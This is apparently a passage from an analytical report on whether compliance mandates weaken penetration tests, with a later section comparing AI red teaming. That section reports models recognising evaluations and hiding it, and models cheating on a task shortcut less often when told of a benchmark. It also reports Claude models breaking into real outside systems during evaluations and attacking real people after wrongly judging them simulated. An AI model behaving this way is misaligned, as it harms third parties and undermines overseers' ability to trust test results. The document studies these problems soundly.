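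The experiment tested scans, not penetration tests. A competent human tester would probably try the login page early on, and might get through where the scanners failed. The results therefore don't measure how good penetration tests are. They show that in a neighbouring market with the same buyers and standard, companies sold certificates for a shop with serious flaws, even though the Council had vetted most of the sellers.

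To see whether real shops had similar problems, Rahaman and colleagues ran their own tool on 1,203 websites that accepted cards. The tool made 17 checks, chosen because they would not disturb a working site. Of the sites tested, 86% had at least one flaw that should have kept them from passing.

The danger is probably smaller than that figure suggests. The most common of these flaws, found on 760 sites, was loading a script from elsewhere without checking that nobody had altered it. A criminal who altered the script could copy card numbers as customers typed them, but would first have to gain access to it. Only 5% of the sites had left a database port open to the internet, and 14% sent sensitive information without encryption. Rahaman and colleagues also assumed that most of the sites had passed a scan, since the sites' banks should have demanded one, but they could not confirm this. The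 flaws may therefore reflect poor scans, or banks that never looked at the results.

For most merchants, banks have only the scans and the self-assessment questionnaire as evidence. Rahaman and colleagues reviewed the longest questionnaire for merchants and judged that an outside scanner could check the answers to 31 of its 340 questions, so the bank has to trust the merchant on the rest.

### Auditors whom the audited company pays

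The best evidence that payment affects what an inspector reports comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state has required heavily polluting factories to hire an outside auditor, who visits three times a year, measures the pollution and reports to the state regulator. The factory chooses and pays the auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to change this arrangement for some factories but not others, as they report in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

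The old system had formal safeguards. Auditors had to meet technical standards and renew their certification every two years. An audit firm could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off anyone who filed false reports. Yet factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while the measurements for a typical textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees. At that price, many auditors can't have been taking all the readings they reported.

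The experiment covered 473 factories over two years. About half stayed under the old rules. For the others, the researchers made these changes:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept the choice.
- They paid the auditors from a central fund, at a flat 45,000 rupees per factory in the first year. This was enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
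- They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The auditors knew about these "back-checks" but not which readings the engineers would repeat.
- In the second year they tied pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per factory, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end, the engineers also made surprise visits to a sample of factories under the old rules, so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with what was coming out of the chimneys and drains. The table gives the results for airborne particles. "Just below the limit" means between 75% and 100% of the legal maximum, where a dishonest auditor might put an invented number to make it look both legal and believable.

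| Readings just below the limit | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditors | 73% | 39% |
| According to the engineers | 19% | 14% |

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of the factories exceeded the limit for particles, while the engineers found that 59% did. Across all the pollutants, 29% of readings were falsely reported as legal. The new rules cut such false reports by about 80%, but the gap between 39% and 14% shows that some continued.

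Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and the same firm reported higher pollution at the factories that had not chosen it. So the new rules improved reporting without replacing bad auditors with good ones. This is relevant to the complaint that honest penetration testers in a bad arrangement will drift towards superficial work. The Gujarat auditors were doing something worse, but changing the arrangement was enough to improve it.

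About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new rules than at those under the old ones. Most of the drop came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. A few extremely dirty factories under the old rules account for part of the difference, and capping their readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. The regulator's severity probably helped, because it gave factories more reason to worry about an accurate report. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off water or power to about one factory in ten, and it kept its harshest penalties for the dirtiest.

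Because the changes came as a package, the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depended on one another. If factories could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still win business, whatever the back-checks revealed. If the price stayed below the cost of the work, a randomly assigned auditor would still have to skip some of it. Bonuses may have mattered separately, because reported pollution at the factories under the new rules jumped just when the bonuses began. But everyone under the new rules became eligible for them at once, so something else could have caused the jump.

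The results convinced the regulator. Gujarat reformed its system in 2015 and now requires auditors to be assigned at random, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a page from J-PAL, the research network to which the four economists belong.

Penetration tests differ from smoke readings in three ways that weaken the comparison. Two engineers who measure the same chimney a few days apart should get similar numbers, and a large gap suggests that one of them is wrong or lying. But good testers may break into the same company by different routes, so a back-check that finds a new vulnerability doesn't prove that the first tester was careless. The auditors in Gujarat also had a fixed list of things to measure, whereas a company can weaken a penetration test by limiting its scope before the tester starts. Finally, some companies want to know their weaknesses, while a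 factory already over the limit has little to gain from an honest reading.

The experiment is strong evidence for one step in the argument, that inspectors skew their reports in favour of whoever hires them, even when they risk losing their licence. The size of the effect among penetration testers is unknown.

### Breaches at companies that had passed

Critics of PCI DSS often cite the breaches at Heartland Payment Systems and Target. An assessor validated Heartland, which processed card payments for merchants, as compliant in April 2008. In January 2009, Heartland announced that intruders had been stealing card data from its network. Target, the American retailer, had also recently been validated as compliant when it lost the details of 40 million cards in 2013 through what Rahaman and colleagues describe as insecure practices inside its network.

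Both breaches led to suits against Trustwave, which the plaintiffs named as the assessor. In March 2014 two banks, Trustmark and Green Bank, sued both Trustwave and Target, but they soon dropped the case, before any court had examined the quality of Trustwave's work. In 2018 two insurers sued Trustwave over the Heartland breach to recover $30 million they had paid out after it. The suits show that the plaintiffs blamed the assessor for their losses, but they are not evidence that it did poor work.

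The two cases prove that a company can pass validation and still lose millions of card numbers. They give little evidence of how often this happens, because critics chose them for being breaches, and a fair count would also include validated companies that thieves attacked without success. Neither case shows that a better penetration test would have prevented the theft, since validation covers the whole standard and the test is only one part of it.

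In March 2009 Ellen Richey, Visa's chief enterprise risk officer, responded to such cases by saying that no company had yet been found to comply with PCI DSS at the time of its breach. That month Visa also removed Heartland from its list of compliant service providers. On this view, a company like Heartland either fell out of compliance after its assessment or never complied, so its breach was not a failure of the standard.

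Hardly any breach could count against the claim. PCI DSS contains hundreds of detailed requirements, and a company must meet all that apply to it, all of the time. After a theft, investigators examine the network knowing that somebody got in and often knowing how. If the intruder used a known flaw, the company had failed to repair it, and if he stayed for months, it had failed to watch its logs. A search this thorough will nearly always find a lapse, and investigators often infer the lapse from the breach itself, which makes the claim close to circular. The claim would mean more if investigators had examined similar companies that had not been breached just as thoroughly and found them compliant.

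According to Digital Transactions' *Nearly Two-Thirds of Organizations Fall Out of PCI Compliance a Year Later* (2015), 80% of the companies in Verizon's 2015 report failed an interim PCI assessment, held between the annual ones, down from 88.9% in the 2014 report and 92.5% in 2013. Only 28.6% were still fully compliant a year after passing.

If thieves picked their victims without regard to compliance, and 92.5% of companies were noncompliant on any given day, the chance that ten victims in a row would all be noncompliant would be 0.925^10, or about 46%. With the lower figure of 80%, it would be about 11%. A much longer run would be hard to explain by chance alone. But investigators search a breached company more thoroughly than an interim assessor searches a working one, so the true share of companies with some lapse is probably higher than Verizon's figures. Visa also made its claim a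 few years before these figures appeared, so the calculation is only a rough guide.

Even if Visa was right, its defence of the standard leaves a problem for anyone who relies on the certificate: a bank or a customer can see that a company passed last spring, but not whether it complies today. Troy Leach, then the Council's chief technology officer, told Digital Transactions that many breached companies had treated compliance as a once-a-year checkup, or had a procedure for responding to attacks and did not follow it. His explanation of the breaches is reasonable, and it also describes the practices that critics were complaining about.

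### Companies that fall behind on testing

Companies have done poorly on testing in Verizon's figures for years. In 2014, 33% of the companies it assessed met the requirement for regular security testing, down from 40% in 2013. In Verizon's 2020 report, the share had risen to 51.9%.

In Verizon's 2024 report, which covers assessments up to 2023, testing was still the requirement that companies were least able to keep up, although Verizon writes that many organisations had become somewhat better at managing their scans and penetration tests. The second-worst requirement in 2023, on secure software, stood at 52.4%, so the share for testing must have been lower.

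Verizon, which published these figures, sells assessments and advice, so it gains when companies worry about falling out of compliance. Its customers are not a random sample, and they change from one report to the next, so the rise from 33% to 51.9% may partly reflect different companies. The later samples also look small. The 2015 report drew on more than 5,000 assessments, while the percentages in the 2024 report fit groups of only about 35 organisations in 2022 and 65 in 2023 (for example, 98.5% is 64 out of 65). In samples that small, a few companies can move a figure by several points.

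More importantly, the figures do not measure the quality of penetration tests. The requirement also covers scans, and a company can fail it through simple oversights. The 2015 report mentions companies that forgot about their scans when an employee left, scanned for external threats but not internal ones, or changed suppliers and lost the results. A company that buys a superficial penetration test on time every year and files the report may pass. The series shows that many companies treat testing as a chore and neglect it. This is consistent with buyers who care mainly about the annual certificate, but also with well-meaning companies that have too few staff.

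### The missing comparison

To settle the argument about incentives, someone would have to compare mandated and voluntary tests of the same or very similar systems. Knowles and colleagues wrote in 2016 that there was no empirical review of how effective penetration testing is in practice. The narrower question of how a mandate affects a test also still seems open.

A testing firm's ordinary business records would not isolate the effect of a compliance rule. The firm could compare the tests that customers bought for PCI DSS with those they bought voluntarily, and the voluntary ones might well be longer and wider. But companies that volunteer for a test probably care more about security to begin with, so the comparison would mix the effect of the rule with a difference between the customers. It would also leave out the companies that would have bought no test at all.

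A better study could also use planted flaws. A researcher could build several copies of one company's network, hide the same weaknesses in each, and hire testing firms to attack them. The researcher would tell half the firms that the customer needed a report for its assessor, and the other half that it wanted to find as many problems as possible, then count the days each firm proposed, the systems it wanted to include and the flaws it found. This would cost far more than the $1,198 that Rahaman and colleagues spent on scans, since a careful penetration test can take weeks of skilled work. It would also show only how testers behave, because a researcher posing as a customer doesn't face a real customer's pressure to protect a budget or please a boss.

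British public bodies might be a good place to study the buyers' side. Some had reason to buy a CHECK test for the systems that the government network required them to test, and a separate, voluntary test for the rest. Where both tests exist, the same organisation bought them with the same staff and much the same budget. An independent team could attack both sets of systems again to see which of the original tests had missed more.

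## How far AI red teaming resembles penetration testing

The remedies that penetration testers tried can help AI red teamers only if the two practices are alike in relevant ways. Researchers who have compared them disagree about what is wrong with AI red teaming. Some want it to follow the established security practice more closely, while others think it is too narrow and should cover far more than a penetration test does.

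### What the comparisons conclude

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) asked whether red teaming was "security theater", a show that reassures people without protecting them. They surveyed 104 research papers and examined public reports of six early exercises, including tests of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Microsoft's Bing Chat and a public event at the DEF CON hacker conference.

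The six exercises had little in common. Two lasted six or seven months before release, while crowdworkers in others spent 30 to 50 minutes on a task. Some testers who were short of time attacked only the areas where harmful answers came easily. Only three of the six reports gave examples of the harmful behaviour, and none gave the full cost. Every exercise found problems, but no developer held back a model because of them, and readers often couldn't tell whether anyone had fixed them. Feffer and colleagues feared that red teaming could turn into "approval-stamping", in which a developer cites the test as assurance without giving details.

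They proposed a list of questions for every exercise. Before the test, the team should state which version of the model it will attack, which threat it is considering and what would count as success. Other questions cover the testers' time and computing power, who may read the report, and who is responsible for repairs. A penetration tester would recognise most of these from a scoping meeting.

The evidence does not fully support the charge that AI red teaming is theatre. Feffer and colleagues acknowledge that developers may do more in private than they publish. They also found that each exercise revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to miss, which an exercise done only for show would be unlikely to do. Releasing a model after red teaming finds problems is weak evidence of theatre, since a retailer whose penetration test finds a hole normally repairs it and stays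 open. The lack of evidence that developers fixed the problems is more worrying. A developer that wants an easy test could answer all the questions truthfully and still have one. The questions would help most if a customer or regulator read the answers and could object.

Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, argue that testers concentrate on the model and neglect the system around it. Suppose a bank's chatbot runs on a model that refuses to discuss other customers' accounts, but the software connecting it to the bank's database never checks who is asking. A test of the model alone would miss this flaw. Majumdar and colleagues want testers to examine the model but also want a much wider review in seven stages, from the first idea for a product to its retirement. Reviewers would start by asking whether the problem needs AI at all.

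Some red teams do test the whole system. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes AI red teaming at Microsoft as an imitation of real attacks on complete systems, though this is the company's own account of its work. The wider review, in which red teaming includes questioning a product's business case and governance, also has no obvious end, and an outsider would struggle to check that anyone had done it properly. The PCI DSS clauses are narrow, but an assessor can see that a company skipped its external test.

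*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) treats AI red teaming as a branch of the older security practice. It draws on a review of 99 papers about AI red teams and 69 about conventional ones. None of the AI papers reported a pre-engagement stage, where the two sides agree on scope and rules. The papers on conventional red teams reported no attacks on AI components, although real attackers use whichever weakness is easiest to exploit, whether it is in an AI component or elsewhere.

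Sinha and colleagues want AI teams to adopt rules of engagement, realistic models of attackers, and established procedures for disclosing flaws. In one of their examples, researchers found a way to extract a model's training data and told OpenAI, which patched the flaw, but Google later released models that had it too. Three of the seven people on Sinha's team also worked on the 2024 paper with Feffer, so their recommendations are better read as a proposed remedy than as an independent second opinion.

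The main objection is that AI is fundamentally different from other software, and that security habits would impose the wrong structure on a field that is still changing fast. Gavin Klondike, a panellist quoted by the Cloud Security Alliance, calls AI red teaming "more holistic" because it also deals with safety and ethics. Sinha and colleagues reply that attackers take the easiest route, whatever the flaw is called. This is a good answer when there is an attacker, but a chatbot can also give dangerous advice to someone who asked an innocent question.

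The model itself may also be a threat. Sinha and colleagues accept that this differs substantially from the usual threats, and compare it to the risk from a disloyal employee. In 2025 they wrote that misaligned systems appeared to pose very little risk or misbehaved only in artificial scenarios. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) has since described four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during evaluations.

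*When 'AI red teaming' becomes security theater*, by a developer of AI testing tools, argues that most AI red teaming is closer to a penetration test than to a red-team exercise, because it usually takes place in a controlled setting with the AI company's cooperation. He says some of it is shallower still, and compares it to running a vulnerability scanner: the tester runs a stock of hostile prompts, collects the answers and produces a nice report. He thinks everyone should do this as a first step, and objects only to calling it red teaming. Penetration testers similarly object to calling a vulnerability scan a penetration test.

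### Who controls the test

Like a merchant buying a penetration test, an AI developer usually decides what to test and when, and picks any outside testers. Feffer and colleagues point out that an internal team may never recommend blocking a release because of a conflict of interest, while an outside team may recommend it but can't enforce it. Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues write in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) that most of the people able to red team at scale work for the AI labs. They also cite the criticism that in-house teams work from the developer's list of harms and overlook harms that users might name.

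Outsiders mostly see what the developer decides to publish. Even the *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), by the specialist evaluation group METR, was based only on Anthropic's own account. Anthropic had the right to veto the review, though it redacted nothing.

Developers can still publish substantial detail. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) devotes more than 60 pages to misalignment and lists ways its conclusions might be wrong, which is far more than a bank usually learns about a merchant.

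### Where the two practices differ

A retailer can list its machines and testers can check that list, but nobody can list everything a person might type into a chatbot, in any language and over a conversation of any length. This difference matters less when testing the whole product than when testing the model alone, because the software around the model has boundaries.

A model can also give different outputs for the same input. The database attack on the retailer's search box works every time until someone fixes the flaw, but an attack on a model may work only occasionally. If an attack succeeds on average once in 200 attempts, a tester who tries it 50 times has a 78% chance of never seeing it work (0.995^50), and would need about 600 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it work. If a million users each tried it once, it would succeed about 5,000 times. The number of attempts is therefore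 part of a test's depth, and a buyer can reduce it without changing the scope. *AVISE* (2026) cites a study that found that most tools for testing the security of language models treat each run as an isolated event.

Many of the flaws that AI red teaming finds cannot be fully fixed. A small change to the code can close the hole in the search box, but a model trained to refuse one version of a harmful request may still comply with another wording. Sinha and colleagues note that researchers have spent over a decade studying images altered to fool image classifiers, with little progress on a defence. Ordinary security has problems like this too, such as Spectre, a family of flaws in modern processors, but they are much less common than in AI. The industry deals with them by patching the known attacks, making new ones harder and adding other layers of protection.

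People also disagree about what counts as a failure in AI red teaming. If a penetration tester reads a retailer's stored card numbers, nobody argues that the system worked as intended. But Feffer and colleagues surveyed 104 papers and found that 69 dealt only with harms whose definition or seriousness people dispute, such as hate speech. Another 19 dealt only with harms that Feffer and colleagues considered unacceptable in any context, such as leaks of private data. They thought this balance was wrong. That is debatable, because a harm can be serious even if people disagree about where it begins, and their disputed group includes instructions for building a bomb.

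Kennedy and colleagues describe an American public exercise with 457 participants in which one task was to make a film guide reveal spoilers. Revealing them counted as a failure because the organisers had defined it as one. A developer that writes its own policy on acceptable answers can similarly reduce the number of findings by changing the policy. In penetration testing, a merchant can leave a server out of scope, but it can't decide that stolen card numbers are acceptable.

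Breaches at companies that had passed a PCI DSS assessment were weak evidence about testing, and AI has an even shorter record. Anthropic found its four incidents by searching its own transcripts. The first search covered about 141,000 and missed one of the four, while a later search of roughly 481 million found no others as serious. All four happened during evaluations built by the same partner, after Claude had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, so they are little help in judging whether a good test result predicts safe behaviour in ordinary use. Harm to users may also be harder to count than card theft, which tends to show up as fraudulent payments.

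Finally, AI has few leading developers and few outside groups able to test them. Specialists can therefore read every report closely, which nobody could do with reports on every merchant that accepts cards. But a tester that offends one developer may lose a large share of its possible work. Having so few developers also makes research harder. The pollution experiment in Gujarat, for example, needed 473 factories.

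### When the target recognises the test

Companies often warn their staff about a penetration test, and the card industry's 2008 guidance advised them to. For some purposes the warning does no harm. An outdated server is just as easy to break into when its administrator expects a test, unless the administrator updates it first. But a company that wants to know whether its night shift would notice an intruder learns little if the staff are expecting one, which is why red-team exercises are usually covert.

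An AI model is the system being tested, as a server is in a penetration test, but it may also behave differently if it takes the situation for a test, as night-shift staff might. Testers can't solve this by keeping the date secret, because the model may recognise an artificial scenario from its details.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests models before their release, published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* in December 2026. It reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developer intends. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

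Earlier figures were lower. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn recalls first seeing such remarks, unprompted, in perhaps 1% or 2% of cases with Claude Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic reported about 29% of transcripts for Claude Mythos Preview, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. These figures come from different tests and aren't directly comparable, but the upward trend seems clear. Models also don't always mention that they have recognised a test. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites UK AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions.

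A model might suspect a test and still behave as it otherwise would, so the 96% figure does not mean that 96% of the results were wrong. We would also need to know how often Mythos 5.2 suspects a test in ordinary use. If it did so in 96% of real tasks too, its behaviour in the tests could still be a fair sample. The danger is greatest if a model can tell tests from real use and behaves differently in them.

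There is some evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut, and it cheated in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The older Fable 5.1's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. A similar experiment would be useful in penetration testing, with warned and unwarned defenders. However, peralice's experiment took only a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative. Telling a model about a test may also affect it differently from letting it work this out.

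cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that Anthropic's tools for reading a model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 32% of those for Opus 5. But cheema found little or no estimate of how large the effect was, or whether it made the behaviour better or worse.

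Recognising that a scenario is artificial can apparently make a model behave better or worse. Google DeepMind researchers, quoted in Gravity7's *The Evaluative Other*, found that this recognition did not reliably improve the behaviour of Gemini models. The models did more unethical things when they took the scenario for a puzzle or a contest.

A model can also be wrong about being in a simulation. During a UK AISI security test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend that testers treat bad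 behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

That advice fits the comparison with warned defenders. A night shift that misses an intruder it was warned about has done worse than one that had no warning, but a shift that catches the intruder may have done so only because of the warning. Similarly, a model's suspicion that it is being tested weakens good results as evidence much more than bad ones.

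Experts who have studied the models closely can still disagree about what a good result means. Anthropic and UK AISI both found that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagree on whether the improvement comes from better training or from awareness of the evaluation. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models itself, argues that outside evaluators need access to a model's internal workings to detect awareness that the model does not put into words.

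### How the incentive complaint applies to AI developers

The complaint about incentives depends on the buyer wanting the certificate more than the security. This seems less true of the leading AI developers than of many merchants. The developers have no close equivalent of PCI DSS validation, and they have their own reasons to look for dangerous behaviour, since the public will blame them for it. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* that the White House has a framework for evaluating the most advanced models but is not publishing it. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much the framework's tests resemble certification.

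The assumption fits better for companies that build products on someone else's model. Forrester's *How To Build AI Red Teams That Actually Work* tells these companies that "Customers want safety reports" and quotes prices from $25,000 for basic automated testing to $200,000 for a full assessment. Forrester sells advice on buying these tests, but if the prices are right, a company that needs only a report can save a lot by choosing basic testing.

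AI developers choose the tester and set the scope and length of the test, as the complaint assumes. They arguably have more control than merchants, because they also often decide what counts as a failure and no standard like PCI DSS sets a minimum scope.

A merchant has to pay for repairs and a retest when a penetration test finds a flaw. An AI developer often can't fully correct a weakness, and its competitors' models probably share it, so one more way around the safety rules may cause little embarrassment. A finding serious enough to delay a major release would be much more expensive. The pressure to avoid findings is therefore probably weak for routine flaws and strong for the few most serious ones.

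The assumption that holds most firmly is that relying parties can't tell a thorough test from a thin one. There is no standard report, and a reader may not know how many times the testers tried each attack. A careful reader can spot some gaps, as cheema did, but can't fill them. If the model recognised the test, even the tester and the developer may not know how far to trust a good result. In that respect the market is closer to Grigg's market for security products than to Akerlof's market for used cars.

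## Scope: who decides what is attacked

A company can narrow the scope of a penetration test by limiting the systems the testers may attack, the methods they may use, or the access and information they start with. An online retailer might leave out the server that checks its administrators' passwords, forbid deceptive emails to its staff, or refuse to give the testers a customer account, which would keep them from seeing the pages behind the login. A criminal could attack in any of these ways, but a list of tested machines would show only that the server was left out.

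### How scopes become too narrow

*The Validity of Penetration Tests* (Michel, 2017) describes an extreme case in which testers received two internet addresses to attack, and the result was taken to represent the security of an entire cloud service. Michel, a professional penetration tester, does not name the company or explain what systems the two addresses led to. He also describes scopes that left out the systems controlling who can log in, or that ruled out basic methods of attack. Companies gained accreditation despite such limits, and some were baffled when testers with a wider scope later broke into the accredited system.

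Accreditation can be worth a lot of money. Michel writes that FedRAMP, the federal programme for cloud services, opened an $80 billion market to private companies. That figure was the government's whole IT budget, so it overstates what cloud providers could win, but even a small share would give a provider good reason to avoid awkward findings.

Some companies draw a narrow scope by mistake, because neither they nor their auditors know everything that is on the network. Michel quotes Rob Joyce, who once ran the hacking unit of the US National Security Agency. Joyce said that network owners know which technologies they meant to use, while his unit knew which ones were really there. An honest company with an incomplete inventory can have the same gap as one that is hiding something, so a good remedy has to catch both.

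Michel offers nine questions for anyone who receives a test report. Five concern scope: what the test covered, what it left out and why, which types of attack the testers did not try, whether they attacked the live system or a copy, and whether that system held and moved real data during the test. The other four are whether the company wanted the test in order to sell something, how many hours it took, how skilled the testers were, and which findings the company did not have to fix.

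A penetration test report may not explain why some systems were left out of the test. For example, the model report in the card industry's 2015 guidance explains why each critical system was a target, but not why other systems were excluded.

### The card industry's rule for exclusions

Under PCI DSS, a company can't put a system out of scope just by leaving it off the list. The PCI Security Standards Council (PCI SSC) sets out a procedure that works roughly like this:

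1. The company defines its cardholder data environment and the critical systems that could affect its security.
2. The company isolates everything it wants to exclude, so that an intruder with full control of an excluded system still could not endanger the card data.
3. The testers go to each supposedly isolated network and look for a way across, starting with a search for machines that respond and services that accept connections.
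4. If they find one, the company either closes it or has the testers carry out a full network penetration test from that side.

The second and third steps make this more than a paperwork exercise, because the company has to make a claim that testers can disprove, whether the company was dishonest or simply didn't know the claim was false.

The Council illustrates the procedure with an invented clothing retailer, Green Clothing, which has six shops and a head office. Each shop has a payment network, with two tills and a server, and a general network, with the manager's computer and a server for the security cameras. Only the payment networks handle card data. Before the test, the retailer describes which other networks can reach them:

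| Starting point | Access to a shop's payment network, according to the retailer | What the testers do |
|---|---|---|
| Head office IT network | Administrators can log in to the payment server | Full network penetration test |
| Head office general network | None | Segmentation test |
| Shop's general network | None | Segmentation test |

The last row is wrong. A firewall in the shop lets all traffic through from the general network to the payment network. The testers also find that an application on the payment server still accepts its default login, which gives them administrator control of the server. An intruder who took over the camera server could therefore have moved on to the machine that handled customers' cards. Green Clothing fixes both faults, and the testers confirm the fixes.

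If the testers had attacked only from the head office IT network, they might still have found the factory login, but they would have had no reason to notice the firewall. The example is fictional, so it shows how the rule should work but not how often it does. But internal barriers matter in practice, since the theft at Target involved insecure practices inside the company's network.

Because Green Clothing says its shops are set up identically, the testers attack only two of them and assume that any flaw they find exists in all six. This assumption is sensible when they find a flaw, but a clean result applies to the other four shops only if the shops really are identical. If one shop had a badly configured firewall, testers who picked two shops at random would miss it two times out of three. The Council allows similar sampling in companies with very many separate networks, as long as the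 testers examine every type of barrier.

The rule also protects only card data. In another of the Council's invented examples, testers attack a hosting company and use weak passwords to take over accounts on the network that serves its offices and most of its customers. They can't get from there to the card systems, so the weak passwords don't affect compliance and nobody retests them. That is reasonable for the card companies, but it means the certificate gives the hosting company's other customers little assurance about their own security.

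### What the tested company still decides

The Council lets each company decide which systems outside the cardholder data environment are critical, because every network is different. It suggests firewalls, servers that check passwords, and the computers that administrators use. Michel's complaint about missing access-control systems suggests that some companies choose badly.

The company may also rule out social engineering, which means tricking people into giving away information or access. A PCI DSS test must take recent threats into account, and these may include deceptive emails. But the Council only suggests that a company that skips social engineering tests consider writing down its reasons, particularly if criminals have recently tried to trick its staff. A company could therefore leave deceptive emails out of its test even if its staff had recently received many of them.

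The Council also acknowledges that success criteria, the agreed stopping points, let the company limit how deep the test goes. Suppose the criterion is control of a computer that an administrator uses to reach card data. Testers who get that far on the second day can stop, and the company never learns whether an intruder could have copied the whole database unnoticed. Stopping early is reasonable because each further step puts a working business at risk, but anyone reading the test report needs to know that the testers stopped because they had reached the agreed point.

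The Council itself sets some limits. When a company uses an off-the-shelf web application, the testers normally check only that it is properly installed and up to date. They do not look for flaws in its code because the company is not responsible for the code, although criminals have no reason to make this distinction.

### The 2026 change to self-assessment criteria

A merchant has to establish which requirements apply to it before anyone discusses which machines to attack. Some large merchants wanted to use the conditions for one of the shorter self-assessment questionnaires to guide what their full assessment covered. For example, a merchant that had outsourced its whole online checkout might say that its website needed no more checks than a small shop's.

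In May 2025, PCI SSC's *Update to FAQ 1331* allowed this if the merchant met every condition for the questionnaire and its assessor agreed that the shorter list was enough to secure the business. Merchants were also supposed to confirm the approach with the card brands and acquirers. According to GuidePoint Security's *Recent Update to FAQ Regarding SAQ Eligibility Criteria*, many merchants and assessors used the answer to justify a smaller and cheaper assessment.

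The Council reversed its position on 4 August 2026. PCI SSC's *Can SAQ eligibility criteria be used as a guide for determining applicability* now says that merchants should not use the questionnaires in this way unless the acquirer or card brand that accepts their proof of compliance has explicitly agreed. PCI SSC's *Revised Update to FAQ 1331* (2026) explains that the earlier answer could lead to misunderstandings about responsibility for compliance.

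According to Reflectiz's *PCI Council Revises FAQ 1331*, merchants had been leaving out requirements such as controlling the scripts on payment pages and detecting tampering with those pages. Reflectiz sells tools for both, so it benefits if more merchants have to comply. But unchecked scripts are a real risk. They were the most common serious flaw that Rahaman and colleagues found when they examined shopping sites.

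The change can affect penetration tests too, because only the longest questionnaire includes the internal test. More importantly, it moves the decision from an assessor whom the merchant pays to an acquirer. The acquirer has some interest in a thorough assessment, though less if it can pass the costs of a theft on to the merchant. GuidePoint also suggests that merchants ask for a blanket approval of all their future assessments, which would mean the acquirer agrees to exclusions it has never seen.

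### FedRAMP's list of attack routes

PCI DSS makes companies justify the systems they exclude, but it leaves them a good deal of freedom over methods. FedRAMP (2022) took a stricter line in version 3 of its *Penetration Test Guidance*, which listed six routes that every test had to cover:

| Route | What the testers attempt |
|---|---|
| Outside to the provider's staff | Trick administrators with deceptive emails |
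| Internet to the cloud service | Break in from the public internet |
| Customer to management systems | Use a customer's access to reach the systems that run the service |
| Customer to customer | Reach another customer's part of the service |
| Mobile app to the service | Attack the service through its mobile app |
| Customer-side software to the service | Attack through programs that run on customers' machines |

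FedRAMP required the test plan to address every attack route or explain why it was out of scope or did not apply. The government official who authorised the service had to approve any departure from the mandatory routes. FedRAMP warned that the assessor might record a missing route as a high-risk finding, and that the official would need time to consider it, which could delay authorisation. A provider in a hurry to start selling therefore had a reason to include an inconvenient attack, whereas under PCI DSS it could usually save time and money by leaving the attack out.

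FedRAMP also required the provider to let the testers' deceptive emails through its spam filters, because the aim was to test the staff. If an employee typed anything into the testers' fake login page, even a made-up password, it counted as a failure.

A list of attack routes can leave out ones that criminals would use. The 2022 version of FedRAMP's guidance dropped a simulated attack from inside the provider's own corporate network, which, according to the assessment firm Coalfire, "was always a challenge to coordinate". That difficulty may be a good reason for testers to dislike the attack, but it doesn't make the attack less attractive to a criminal. Criticism also continued after FedRAMP published the first version of its guidance in 2015. Two years later, Michel was still using FedRAMP as one of his examples of how compliance distorts tests, though he does not say whether the case of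 the two addresses fell under FedRAMP.

FedRAMP has since moved away from the list. In June 2026 it introduced new rules and opened FedRAMP 20x to cloud providers generally. This newer route to certification relies more on measurable evidence. The older route, Rev5, will close to new applicants on 11 June 2027, according to FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026).

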